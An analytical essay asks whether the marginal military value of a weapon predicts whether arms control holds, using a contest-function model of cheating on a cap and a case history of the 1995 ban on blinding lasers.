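# Does the shape of a technology's military value predict whether arms control succeeds?

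## Arms control and the shape of military value

Arms control is any restraint, agreed or tacit, that states accept on developing, testing, making, holding, spreading or using a weapon. Rulers and governments have tried it for centuries, on weapons such as poison, crossbows, battleships and nuclear missiles, with very uneven results. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), on its page *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, gives this as an example of a weapon banned before it was ever used, and the ban has largely held. Governments also restricted bombing from the air early, in 1899 and 1907, but those limits collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of attempts from ancient India to the present, rate the laser ban "successful" and the early air-bombing rules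 "short lived" or "failed".

Arms control may succeed for some weapons and fail for others because of how a weapon's usefulness grows as a state acquires more of it. If extra capability soon stops adding to a state's advantage, the state loses little by stopping, so limits should hold. But if each increase adds at least as much advantage as the last, every state has a continuing reason to increase its capability again. Rival explanations emphasize stigma and law, or whether states can check one another's compliance. These explanations are hard to choose between, mostly because "success" and "value" can each mean several things.

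### What counts as arms control

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American strategists, gave the most widely used definition of arms control in 1961, and Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes it at length. They argued that enemies can practise arms control because they share some interests. Both sides want to avoid an accidental war, spend less on competing, and limit the violence if war comes. The political theorist Hedley Bull defined arms control more narrowly as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy", a phrase that Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* repeats.

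States can apply that restraint at different points in a weapon's life. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 restricts access to nuclear weapons for states that lack them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted testing. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers development, production and stockpiles as well as use. The American and Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s let both sides keep their weapons but capped the numbers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but left states free to make and store it. The stage matters a good deal in judging what a state gave up, because a government that stops testing a missile it already trusts sacrifices much less than one that scraps the missile.

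Countries can also show restraint without a written agreement. Scharre and Lamberth count the American and Soviet decisions not to pursue neutron bombs (nuclear weapons that kill mainly by radiation) as tacit cooperation. Such cooperation is hard to confirm while it is happening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did the same, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reported. On 17 February, a senior State Department official said he knew of no such agreement, according to RFE/RL. Both statements could be true even if neither side added a warhead, so observers could judge whether there was restraint only by what each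 country did with its forces.

### When a limit has succeeded

Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful when states restrain which weapons they develop, how many they build, or how they deploy or use them. Signing an agreement is not enough. But restraint means doing less than a state would otherwise have done, and nobody can observe what it would otherwise have done.

A high rate of compliance with a treaty may show only that its rules were easy to follow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She compares concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, with concerts in a district that made no cuts. Her orchestras have switched to easier pieces, so players in both districts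 make about equally few mistakes, and she wrongly concludes that rehearsals are useless. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break.

Their remedy is to measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate this with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff and promise each other equal cuts. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but beyond about 37 percent, even the threat of permanent retaliation is too weak to deter cheating. The numbers are specific to tariffs, but the logic also applies to weapons, so perfect compliance with a shallow limit is poor evidence that a deep one would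 last.

If states keep limits best on weapons they never wanted, then the best-kept limits restrain states least and barely count as successes. This is a problem for the view that military value decides whether arms control succeeds. Military value is a useful explanation only for weapons that states did want, where they could have gone further but stopped.

Each case needs an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing, or the trend just before it. In some cases there are also forecasts. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades. Scharre and Lamberth, who count nine, call the treaty a tremendous success by that standard. But the forecasts may have been too high, in which case the treaty gets credit for preventing proliferation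 that would not have happened without it either.

The 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines shows that a limit can look stronger than it is. The ban changed what states did, and they have removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines since signing it. But Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many governments, in the calm after the Cold War, felt they were giving up weapons they were not using. After Russia invaded Ukraine, mines began to look useful again to Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia. All five had left the treaty by late February 2026, citing their security, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*. Most members stayed in, so the ban is not a failure, but it shows that arms control can succeed only in part or only for a time.

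Whether arms control succeeded also depends on what a government wanted from it. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) separates three aims: disarmament, stability (removing weapons that reward striking first) and advantage over a rival. In the naval treaties between the world wars, for instance, Britain and the United States limited Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. An American admiral and a pacifist could have judged that arrangement very differently. Asking only whether behaviour changed avoids this disagreement, but leaves open whether the change benefited anyone.

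### Total value and marginal value

A weapon has military value if it helps a state win, deter or do something in war that it could not otherwise do. Scharre and Lamberth treat military value as the most important influence on whether states want a limit. But "value" here usually means the value of having the weapon at all, whereas most decisions are about having more of it.

The total value of a capability, V(n), is the advantage that a state gets from n units of it, given what its rival already has. The marginal value, V(n+1) − V(n), is the advantage from one more unit. The units might be warheads, kilometres of range or bits in an encryption key. Total value can be enormous while marginal value is close to zero.

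The State Department's *Editorial Note*, part of its official history of US foreign policy, summarises 1960s Pentagon studies of retaliation after a Soviet attack. The studies estimated that one hundred warheads of one megaton each would kill about 37 million people and destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry. Two hundred would destroy 72 percent, so the second hundred would add only 13 percentage points.

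Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had already made a similar argument in 1961. The Air Force and Navy were asking for forces that would cost about $10 billion more over five years than the ones he recommended. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, objected that the extra capability "runs up against strongly diminishing returns". His staff had estimated what each force would destroy in 1967, in a middling case and in one where nearly everything went badly for the United States. Some of the results, in percent of each target destroyed:

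| Target | McNamara's force, middling case | Services' force, middling case | McNamara's force, bad case | Services' force, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and industrial floor space | 79 | 79 | 68 | 68 |
| Bomber bases | 94 | 99 | 81 | 99 |
| Support airfields | 72 | 96 | 7 | 78 |
| Unprotected long-range missile sites | 82 | 97 | 43 | 97 |
| Hardened long-range missile sites | 7 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

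The figures fully support McNamara on cities, where 1,710 additional weapons on alert add nothing. They support him much less on military targets, especially in the bad case, where the larger force destroys 78 percent of the support airfields and the smaller one destroys 7 percent. The value curve had therefore flattened for a planner who wanted to threaten Soviet cities, but was still rising for one who wanted to destroy Soviet forces and feared the worst. Because the shape of a weapon's value depends on its purpose and on how pessimistic the buyer is, two honest officials can disagree about it using the same table.

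A flat curve does not produce restraint by itself either. It means that a state loses little military value by forgoing more weapons, but the state may still build them. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, a White House memorandum of 1963, reports that Carl Kaysen, who had commented on the Pentagon's plans, seemed to believe that 950 Minuteman missiles could do almost the same job as 1,200. Kaysen nevertheless did not press for a reduction.

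The distinction between total and marginal value still helps explain some outcomes. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure of worldwide nuclear disarmament to the military value of nuclear weapons, but they count the American and Russian caps on nuclear numbers as a success. If only total value mattered, the caps should have failed too. Marginal value could explain both outcomes, because disarmament would require a state to give up even its first hundred warheads, while a cap requires it to give up only the last ones.

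### Five shapes

The simplest curve is flat from the start, because the weapon adds no military value in any quantity. Cavalry sabres, for example, would not help an army's drone pilots, however many it issued. States can ban such a weapon without losing any military advantage, so we learn very little from the ban.

Under diminishing returns, later units add less military value than early ones. At a supply depot that needs guarding at night, the first searchlight covers the gate, the next few cover the fences, and the tenth lights ground that the guards could already see.

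A threshold is a level at which value jumps, with little gained just below it or far above it. Soldiers attacking a ten-metre wall have no use for a nine-metre ladder. An eleven-metre ladder gets them over, and a twenty-metre one is no more useful.

When returns rise, each added unit is worth more than the last, the opposite of the searchlight case. Suppose a tank company is fitting its tanks with radios. The second radio creates one link, while the tenth creates nine, because it can reach every radio already installed. Five radios give ten links and ten radios give forty-five, so a company that wanted ten radios but agrees to stop at five gives up most of the links.

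Military value can also turn negative when using a weapon harms the user. A small grass fire lit in front of the enemy may give a commander a smokescreen, but a large one may burn down his own camp when the wind changes. Fear of reprisal can similarly make a weapon less attractive to use, but that loss depends on the enemy's ability to retaliate, so it needs to be treated separately. Otherwise every case of successful deterrence would count as low military value, and the explanation could never be proved wrong.

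Real weapons combine these shapes. The radios bring rising returns at first, but the curve goes flat once every tank has one, because more radios add no value. Where a limit falls on the curve can matter as much as the curve's shape, since a cap of twelve radios would not constrain a company with ten tanks.

### The cases and the questions

Six regimes provide most of the evidence. States banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 and their production and possession in 1993. They banned biological weapons in 1972, in a convention with no inspectors. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers outlawed a weapon that armies could have built but had not yet used. In 2022 the United States pledged to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and other governments made the same pledge. UN members have endorsed voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one against damaging another country's critical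 infrastructure in peacetime. During the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software above a certain strength. Older limits on bombers, battleships and nuclear arsenals make a useful comparison, because those weapons were widely seen as valuable.

Each case raises the same questions:

1. What shape of value did governments see at the time? Hindsight is dangerous here. Anyone who reads the shape off the outcome will find that it predicts the outcome every time.
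2. Could the parties check compliance, by inspection, by satellite or by simply watching, and could they do it soon enough to respond?
3. Was there a stigma, a shared judgement that using the weapon is shameful however useful it may be?
4. How many states had to agree? Two superpowers can strike a complicated bargain that would defeat a hundred governments.
5. Did behaviour change, compared with the best available guess at what states would have done anyway?

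Six regimes are too few to settle the matter by counting, and they are not fully independent, since later bans borrowed from earlier ones. Many limits also fit every explanation. If a weapon is nearly useless, widely despised and easy to spot, every explanation predicts that a ban will hold, so its success favours none of them. The informative cases are those where the explanations predict different outcomes, such as a useful weapon that states gave up, or a ban that lasted although nobody could check compliance.

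## The view that limits hold where more capability buys little

The idea that states limit only the weapons they can spare goes back at least to the 1920s, when M. W. Royse studied the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907. Governments met there to agree on rules for war, including rules for new weapons. In *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), Royse concluded that such conferences restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". The delegates left armies free to use high explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes, but condemned exploding bullets, expanding bullets and the dropping of bombs from free balloons, which drift with the wind.

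The balloon rule is Royse's best evidence. In 1899 the delegates unanimously banned bombing from the air for five years, when the free balloon was nearly worthless as a bomber. By 1907 inventors had built steerable airships, and aeroplanes were beginning to fly. France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had all accepted the original ban, did not ratify its renewal (Watts 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*). The rule and most of the governments had not changed, so the change in the aircraft is the obvious explanation.

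Exploding bullets had a similar history. The Russian army adopted them in 1863 to blow up ammunition wagons, and by 1867 it had a version that also exploded on hitting soft targets, such as soldiers. At a conference in St Petersburg in 1868, governments agreed not to use them. Royse thought the governments gave up little, because the bullets were inefficient against troops. Prussia wanted the conference to consider other military uses of science, but Britain and other powers refused. Airmen found exploding bullets useful in the First World War, and in 1923 the lawyers who drafted rules for air warfare allowed them again.

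### Six criteria, eight traits and a balance

Watts, an American law professor and army reserve lawyer, asked which weapons governments have been willing to regulate. He too puts effectiveness first. Some weapons are effective because they let an army reach targets it otherwise could not, as incendiaries do with soldiers in fortifications. Others, such as atomic bombs, can decide a war or greatly shorten it.

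His other five criteria matter less. Novelty has a mixed record, since governments accepted early limits on gas but resisted early limits on submarines. Weapons already deployed are harder to ban, because armies have come to depend on them. Medically compatible weapons, meaning those that cause ordinary wounds field hospitals can treat, tend to escape regulation, while governments readily banned fragments that do not show up on X-rays. Disruptive weapons have nearly always reached the battlefield, even when powerful people tried to stop them, as a medieval Church council did with the crossbow. Notoriety makes a weapon easier to limit, because public disgust can push governments to give up weapons they would rather keep.

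The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof looked only at bans. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists eight traits that make a ban more likely to succeed:

1. The weapon causes more suffering than it takes to disable a soldier.
2. Its users cannot aim it at military targets alone, or cannot control its effects.
3. It is ineffective.
4. Another weapon can do the same job.
5. The ban is clear and narrow.
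6. The ban builds on an earlier rule.
7. The public is concerned, and campaigners are active.
8. Enough states commit themselves, including those that make and use the weapon.

Crootof does not rank the eight, but she finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and did what nothing else at the time could do. She names two possible exceptions to the rule that effective weapons escape bans: chemical weapons and antipersonnel mines. Five states have left the mine ban since she wrote, which makes it a weaker exception.

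Later the same year Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combined her list with Watts's into twelve conditions, starting with ineffectiveness and the existence of other means. Watts surveys 13 kinds of weapon, and Crootof lists nine kinds of weapon or warfare, eight of which are also in his survey. With so few cases, some combination of twelve conditions will fit almost any record of success and failure.

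Scharre and Lamberth reduce both lists to whether states want a limit and whether one could work. States want a limit when a weapon's "perceived horribleness" outweighs its military value. Horribleness includes cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and any threat to the political or military order. A limit can work when its rules are clear, states can follow them and check that others do too, and few states have to agree.

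Germany's sawback bayonet of the First World War is a simple example of how a weapon's drawbacks can outweigh its military value. Its serrated edge was meant for sawing wood but reportedly caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they found with one, and the army lost only a convenient saw.

Scharre and Lamberth think factors other than military value also matter. Even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot, so they argue that many more armies would use gas if only usefulness mattered. Still, in a later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law, goes a little further in a Hoover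 Institution essay, writing that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

### From the level of value to its shape

Most of these writers judge a weapon by its total value, but a government tempted to break a limit cares about marginal value.

Parts of the lists already support this view. One example is Crootof's fourth trait, that another weapon can do the same job, since even a very effective weapon can add little for an army that has a good substitute. Watts observes that states may refuse to ban a weapon but accept limits on how they use it. Incendiaries seem to fit this pattern. They remain lawful against enemy soldiers, but a treaty protocol restricts their use where civilians are concentrated. That difference would make sense if fire is very useful against a bunker but much less useful against a target in a town, which an army could destroy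 in other ways.

The shape of a technology's military value therefore helps to predict where a limit might hold, as well as whether one will. It also helps to explain why states cheat. A state may sign a treaty knowing that the weapon is useful, and whether it later cheats may depend on the extra advantage it would gain by breaking the rule, minus what it would lose when the other side found out.

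### A cap and a cheat

A small model makes this comparison explicit using a contest function, a formula that converts two rivals' efforts into their chances of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock developed the best-known version to study rivals who spend money pursuing a privilege. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, noted that the same idea applies to wars, lawsuits, strikes and elections. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review the theory behind such formulas and group the ways of deriving them into four types, all of which can produce the family that includes Tullock's.

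In Tullock's version, a side's chance of prevailing is

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

where x is its own capability, y is its rival's, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A side with twice its rival's capability has a 59 percent chance if m = 0.5, but an 89 percent chance if m = 3.

Suppose two states agree to cap a capability at one unit each. With x and y both equal to 1, each has a 0.50 chance of winning, whatever m is. Then one of them secretly builds up to 1.5 units. If m = 0.5, the formula uses the square root of 1.5, about 1.22, and the cheat's chance rises to 1.22/2.22, or 0.55. If m = 1, it rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. If m = 3, the formula uses the cube of 1.5, about 3.38, and the chance rises to 3.38/4.38, or 0.77. If the prize is worth 100 in each round, cheating gains the state about 5 per round when m = 0.5, 10 when m = 1 and 27 when m = 3.

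The cheat also loses the savings from the limit. Suppose each side would otherwise spend 10 a round on racing. The other side sees the cheating after one round and ends the deal for good. Both then race and end up level again, each with a chance of 0.50 as before but now spending 10 a round. Governments care less about the future than the present, so suppose each round counts 0.7 as much as the one before. The losses, starting in the next round, are 7, 4.9, 3.43 and so on, which add up to 10 × 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or about 23.3.

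The cap holds when m is 0.5 or 1, because a gain of 5 or 10 is not worth a loss of 23.3. It fails when m is 3, because the gain of 27 exceeds that loss. The prize, the savings and the punishment are the same in all three cases. The cap stops holding at an m of about 2.5.

The numbers are invented, and modest changes alter the answer. If each round counted 0.75 as much as the one before, the future loss would be 30, and the cap would hold even with m = 3. It would also hold if the limit saved each side 12 a round instead of 10, so a more expensive arms race makes a limit easier to keep. The model omits the cost of the extra half unit, and including it would make cheating slightly less attractive. Slow detection would make cheating more attractive, and a lead that widened by itself would undermine the assumption that the rival can catch up.

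Ending the deal for good is a harsh punishment, and real governments might negotiate a new one. If the two sides restored the cap after three rounds of racing, the loss would be about 15, still enough to deter a cheat who stood to gain 10. Lamberth and Scharre cite some evidence that violations bring retaliation, a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always responded with violations of its own. A government may respond more cautiously to a breach in peacetime, though.

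### Why diminishing returns are not enough

The model does not show that a limit is safe whenever returns diminish. The table divides the cheat's build-up into five equal steps and gives the percentage points each step adds to the cheat's chance of prevailing.

| Cheat's capability (rival has 1) | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
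| 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 1.3 to 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 1.4 to 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

Returns diminish in every column. With m = 3 the cap fails anyway, because the steps are large even as they shrink.

Hirshleifer shows why this happens. If m is 1 or less, the curve flattens from the start. If m is above 1, the curve steepens until x/y reaches ((m − 1)/(m + 1)) to the power 1/m, then flattens. For m = 3 that point is 0.79, so extra capability helps most when a state has about four-fifths as much as its rival. The point is always below 1, so the curve is already flattening when the two are level, however decisive a lead may be.

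A state's temptation to cheat depends on how much the lead it can build would raise its chance of prevailing. To gain more than 23.3, it has to raise that chance above about 0.73. This takes only 1.4 times its rival's capability if m = 3, but 2.75 times if m = 1 and about 7.6 times if m = 0.5. So a cap could fail even with m = 1 if a state could triple its capability in the single round before its rival responded.

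Under the same formula, two rivals can also have different incentives to build more. Suppose m = 3 and a treaty allows one side 0.6 units and the other 1. Another 0.1 units would raise the weaker side's chance of winning by 7.8 percentage points, but the stronger side's by only 3.8. The naval treaties between the world wars set the same ratio, and may have given Japan this stronger incentive to build if a lead at sea was as decisive as m = 3 implies.

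Hirshleifer doubted that Tullock's formula suits most real wars. He thought that an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger, which means that the curve should be steepest when the sides are level. He therefore proposed a formula based on the difference between the two sides' capabilities instead of their ratio:

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k replaces m, and e is the constant 2.718. Setting k to 0.5, 1 and 3 makes the two curves equally steep when the sides are level, and the gains from cheating are then about 6, 12 and 32. The cap still holds in the same two cases and fails in the other.

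The two formulas give different results for very low caps. Suppose the cap is 0.1 units and a cheat adds half a unit, as before. With m = 1, Tullock's formula gives the cheat six times its rival's capability and a gain of 36, enough to break the deal. Hirshleifer's formula gives a gain of 12, the same as with the higher cap, because it depends only on the difference in capability. If the cap is zero, the smallest amount of capability raises a cheat's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent under Tullock's formula but barely changes it under Hirshleifer's.

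The choice of formula matters when deciding whether to cap a weapon or abolish it. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information, and the difference formula suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. We can't tell from either description what would happen if one state hid a few nuclear weapons while its rival had none. But those few weapons would probably be worth much more against a rival with none than against a rival with a thousand, which favours the ratio formula. This suggests that abolition would be harder to maintain than a cap.

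### Was the weapon useless before the ban?

This view assumes that someone can tell how valuable a weapon was. Critics can object that the reasoning is circular if we call a weapon useless because states gave it up, and then use its uselessness to explain why they did.

Scholars disagree about whether the ban on chemical weapons supports this view, partly because they disagree about how useful the weapons are. Watts thinks they never offered enough advantage to count as effective, so he sees the ban as support. Crootof thinks they have proved useful in many situations, so she sees it as an exception. Scharre and Lamberth say the weapons are useful, but that their horribleness and the fear of retaliation in kind together outweigh the advantage. Nobody has a way to measure horribleness, so it is hard to see what outcome would have proved Scharre and Lamberth wrong.

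A ban can also make a weapon less useful than it would otherwise have become. Most new weapons have drawbacks, and armies keep improving them until they find suitable uses for them. According to The American Legion's *The World's Red Line*, this has not happened with chemical weapons. If the ban and the disgust behind it stopped armies from improving gas, then the limited value of gas today is partly a result of the ban and cannot fully explain why the ban exists.

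The remedy is to rely on judgements that officials recorded before the limit existed. Staff studies, budgets, equipment orders and minutes of negotiations can show what governments thought they were giving up. McNamara's 1961 estimates qualify because he made them years before any treaty capped the missiles. Ideally, a researcher would classify each weapon from such papers without looking at what happened next. If officials wrote that each addition to their arsenal would bring a large advantage, and their government then accepted a limit and kept it for decades, that case would count against the value view, even if researchers later decided that the weapon had been overrated.

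Governments act on what they believe even when they are wrong, so the bigger problem is that officials may not have written what they believed. An air force that wants money has a reason to exaggerate what more bombers would do. Campaigners have a reason to understate what a weapon can do, and Watts notes that they now bring detailed studies of how poorly a weapon performs. What a government spent on a weapon just before the negotiations is usually better evidence of what it believed than what its delegates said there.

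Early judgements can also conflict. The American Legion's article describes a long record of contradictory assessments of gas. Some assessors thought it was useful and here to stay, while others thought different weapons could do its job. A researcher can still make the judgement of a weapon's value fit the known outcome by quoting only one group.

Moral attitudes may also shape judgements of military value. Royse conceded that "most notions of effectiveness are merely products of the common culture of the time". An officer who thinks poison dishonourable may never ask how well it works, so his low opinion of it may reflect stigma as much as military value. Historians cannot separate the two using early records unless those records include reasons, such as test results or casualty estimates.

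Records from the time of signing are better for explaining why governments accepted a limit than why it lasted. A staff study from that year cannot show what the weapon would have been worth thirty years later, after research that the limit discouraged. States that stayed outside the limit or broke it provide some evidence, since they had less reason to hold back. Even so, using the records avoids the crudest form of circularity, which is to judge the weapon's value only by whether the limit held.

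### Whose value, and when

A weapon can be worth a lot to one state and little to another. In 1856 the major European powers agreed to abolish privateering, the licensing of private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. Britain and France, which had large navies, called privateering barbarous. The United States had a small navy and would have relied on privateers in a war, so it refused to sign unless private property at sea became immune from capture.

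A strong state may even wish that a weapon it could build did not exist. In the introduction to Royse's book, Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy describes how the American inventor Robert Fulton offered his submarine to Britain after working in France. In October 1805 Fulton blew up a ship in front of the prime minister, William Pitt. Earl St Vincent, a British admiral, thought Pitt a fool for encouraging a kind of war "which they who commanded the seas did not want". Six days after the demonstration, the British navy destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar, and the government gave Fulton no more help. Britain already ruled the sea, so submarines stood to help its enemies much more than Britain itself.

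Such differences matter because a limit can fail when only one important state finds cheating worthwhile. Suppose m = 1 in the model, but one state values the prize at 300 instead of 100. It would gain 30 by cheating and lose 23.3, while its rival would still gain only 10. Averaging the two would be misleading, because the state with more to gain decides whether the cap survives. It helps if some states care little either way. At The Hague in 1907, the American delegates had so little interest in air power that they voted both for proposals to ban bombing from the air and for proposals to regulate it.

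A weapon's military value can also rise or fall over time. Watts notes that weapons which reach previously safe targets lose some of their effect once the other side has built defences. Aircraft, by contrast, became more valuable between 1899 and 1907. Governments often cannot tell in advance whether a technology's value will rise or fall, and Scharre and Lamberth observe that this can make them reluctant to give it up. The delegates of 1899 avoided this problem by letting their ban expire after five years. Royse points out that even enthusiasts did not expect aircraft to have practical military use by then.

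## The view that stigma and law decide, and the ban on blinding lasers

In the late 1890s the British army found that bullets from its new rifle made small wounds that seldom killed at once. Its munitions factory at Dum Dum, outside Calcutta, began making bullets that expanded on impact and did far more damage. At The Hague in 1899 other governments condemned these "dum-dum" bullets, although a British delegate argued that soldiers needed them in colonial wars. By 1907 Britain had accepted the ban. Some officers still wanted the bullets, but the government worried about its reputation.

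Military value does not easily explain the British change of mind, since the bullets were presumably as destructive in 1907 as in 1899. A rival view, developed by the political scientist Richard Price in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), is that shame and law can restrain governments even from using weapons that their soldiers want. Price accepts that gas shells were fairly easy to ban in 1899 because delegates presumed that armies could do without them. Armies then used gas throughout the First World War, yet the norm against it survived and grew stronger. Price argues that this was because the 1899 rule had already marked gas as a weapon for the law to deal with. If he is right, a rule can remain in force after governments' original reasons for making it no longer apply.

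### Grafting and early rules

Campaigners against a new weapon often tie it to one that people already condemn, which Price calls "grafting". This depends partly on a real resemblance between the two weapons and partly on campaigners deliberately stressing it. For example, when critics said expanding bullets violated the 1868 ban on exploding bullets, the British government replied that expanding bullets did not explode. It had much more trouble answering the charge that they violated the spirit of the ban.

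Grafting is especially useful against a weapon that nobody has used yet, because there are no victims to photograph. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American delegate in 1899, objected to the ban on gas shells, arguing that nobody could yet prove them cruel. When such evidence is missing, campaigners can compare the new weapon to an older one with a bad name.

Neil Renic, a researcher on armed conflict, devoted a seminar at Oxford University to the timing of weapons rules, comparing those made before a weapon reaches battle with those made during its early use and after long use. The argument for acting early is that each rule gives later negotiators something to build on, even if states break it at first. For example, governments never adopted the rules for air warfare that lawyers drafted in 1923, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s.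 In 1977 governments finally agreed on rules for attacking targets on land from the air.

This argument is hard to test. If every broken rule counts as groundwork for a later one, no failure can count against the theory. A treaty signed in 1977 also did nothing for people whose cities burned in 1943. Self-interest can also look like stigma. Some delegates at The Hague supported the ban on expanding bullets because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain. Even people who favour early rules concede that a ban is most likely to succeed when a weapon offends people morally and is not very useful. Blinding lasers had both features, so how governments came to ban them matters more than the fact that they did.

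### The weapon

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. These lasers can also injure people's eyes, because the eye focuses a beam of visible or near-infrared light onto a tiny point on the retina, making it about 100,000 times more intense, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse by gathering more light. Doctors cannot repair the damage, and goggles that block one wavelength do not protect against a laser that uses another.

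American companies began developing laser weapons in the mid-1970s. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) lists a laser for tanks and helicopters that the Pentagon cancelled in 1983 and one for aircraft that it cancelled in 1986. Later projects included Stingray, which the army mounted on vehicles, and the portable Dazer and Cobra. The most advanced portable weapon was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted onto an M16 rifle. The army described it as a device for finding and disabling enemy optical equipment, but also said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet.

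Other countries had similar interests. McCall (1997) reports in *Blinded by the Light* that Britain put a "laser dazzle sight" on warships, and that a British minister later admitted the navy had used dazzlers in the 1982 Falklands War. McCall also cites accounts of Soviet troops aiming laser rangefinders at Chinese soldiers in the 1970s. American military doctors thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, partly because of reports of such injuries. So the usual claim that governments banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them is true only of weapons built to blind, because soldiers had probably been injuring one another's eyes with other lasers for years.

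### From science fiction to a treaty

Sweden proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. At an international Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. A few states that were interested in the weapons objected. Doswald-Beck (1996), a Red Cross lawyer who worked on the ban, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care that new weapons were lawful. Sweden then raised the subject twice at the United Nations and met the same indifference.

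The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, held four meetings of experts on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991. The experts first asked whether anyone was likely to make these weapons in quantity, then studied the technology and the medicine. At their third meeting they compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban said it was no worse. The last meeting brought together 37 officials from 22 countries. They disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding soldiers, but most wanted a specific treaty.

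Many governments were still hard to persuade. Doswald-Beck recalls that officials readily agreed the law should protect civilians but had difficulty with the idea of limiting how armies could injure soldiers in battle. A laser beam did not kill and did not hit bystanders at random, so the familiar objections to cruel weapons did not fully apply.

In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 ... Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, a clear case of grafting. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and groups of war veterans joined the campaign. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a treaty. The United States was the only country to oppose any treaty, and the following month President Clinton told members of Congress that negotiations might distract governments from the more urgent problem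 of landmines.

That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. In its sales leaflet, Norinco promised "to injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The tripod-mounted device weighed nearly 73 pounds, and Norinco said it could injure eyes two to three kilometres away. The American LCMS was also close to production. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign because ministries could no longer dismiss the weapons as a distant problem.

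In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. The Pentagon began a high-level review, and on 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in favour of a treaty. On 31 August the army signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training units, but the next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and would support a ban. On 5 October, while negotiators in Vienna were settling the final wording, the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS. The conference adopted the ban on 13 October as Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which governments can add rules on particular weapons. The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

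### What the protocol forbids

Protocol IV forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, including eyes with spectacles or contact lenses. The ban covers weapons for which blinding is the only combat function or, as the ICRC puts it, "one of their combat functions". The American delegation had proposed the words "specifically designed" and said that they covered weapons with several functions, but the French took them to mean "exclusively designed". The ICRC persuaded the delegates to make the American reading explicit in the text by including the phrase about "one of their combat functions".

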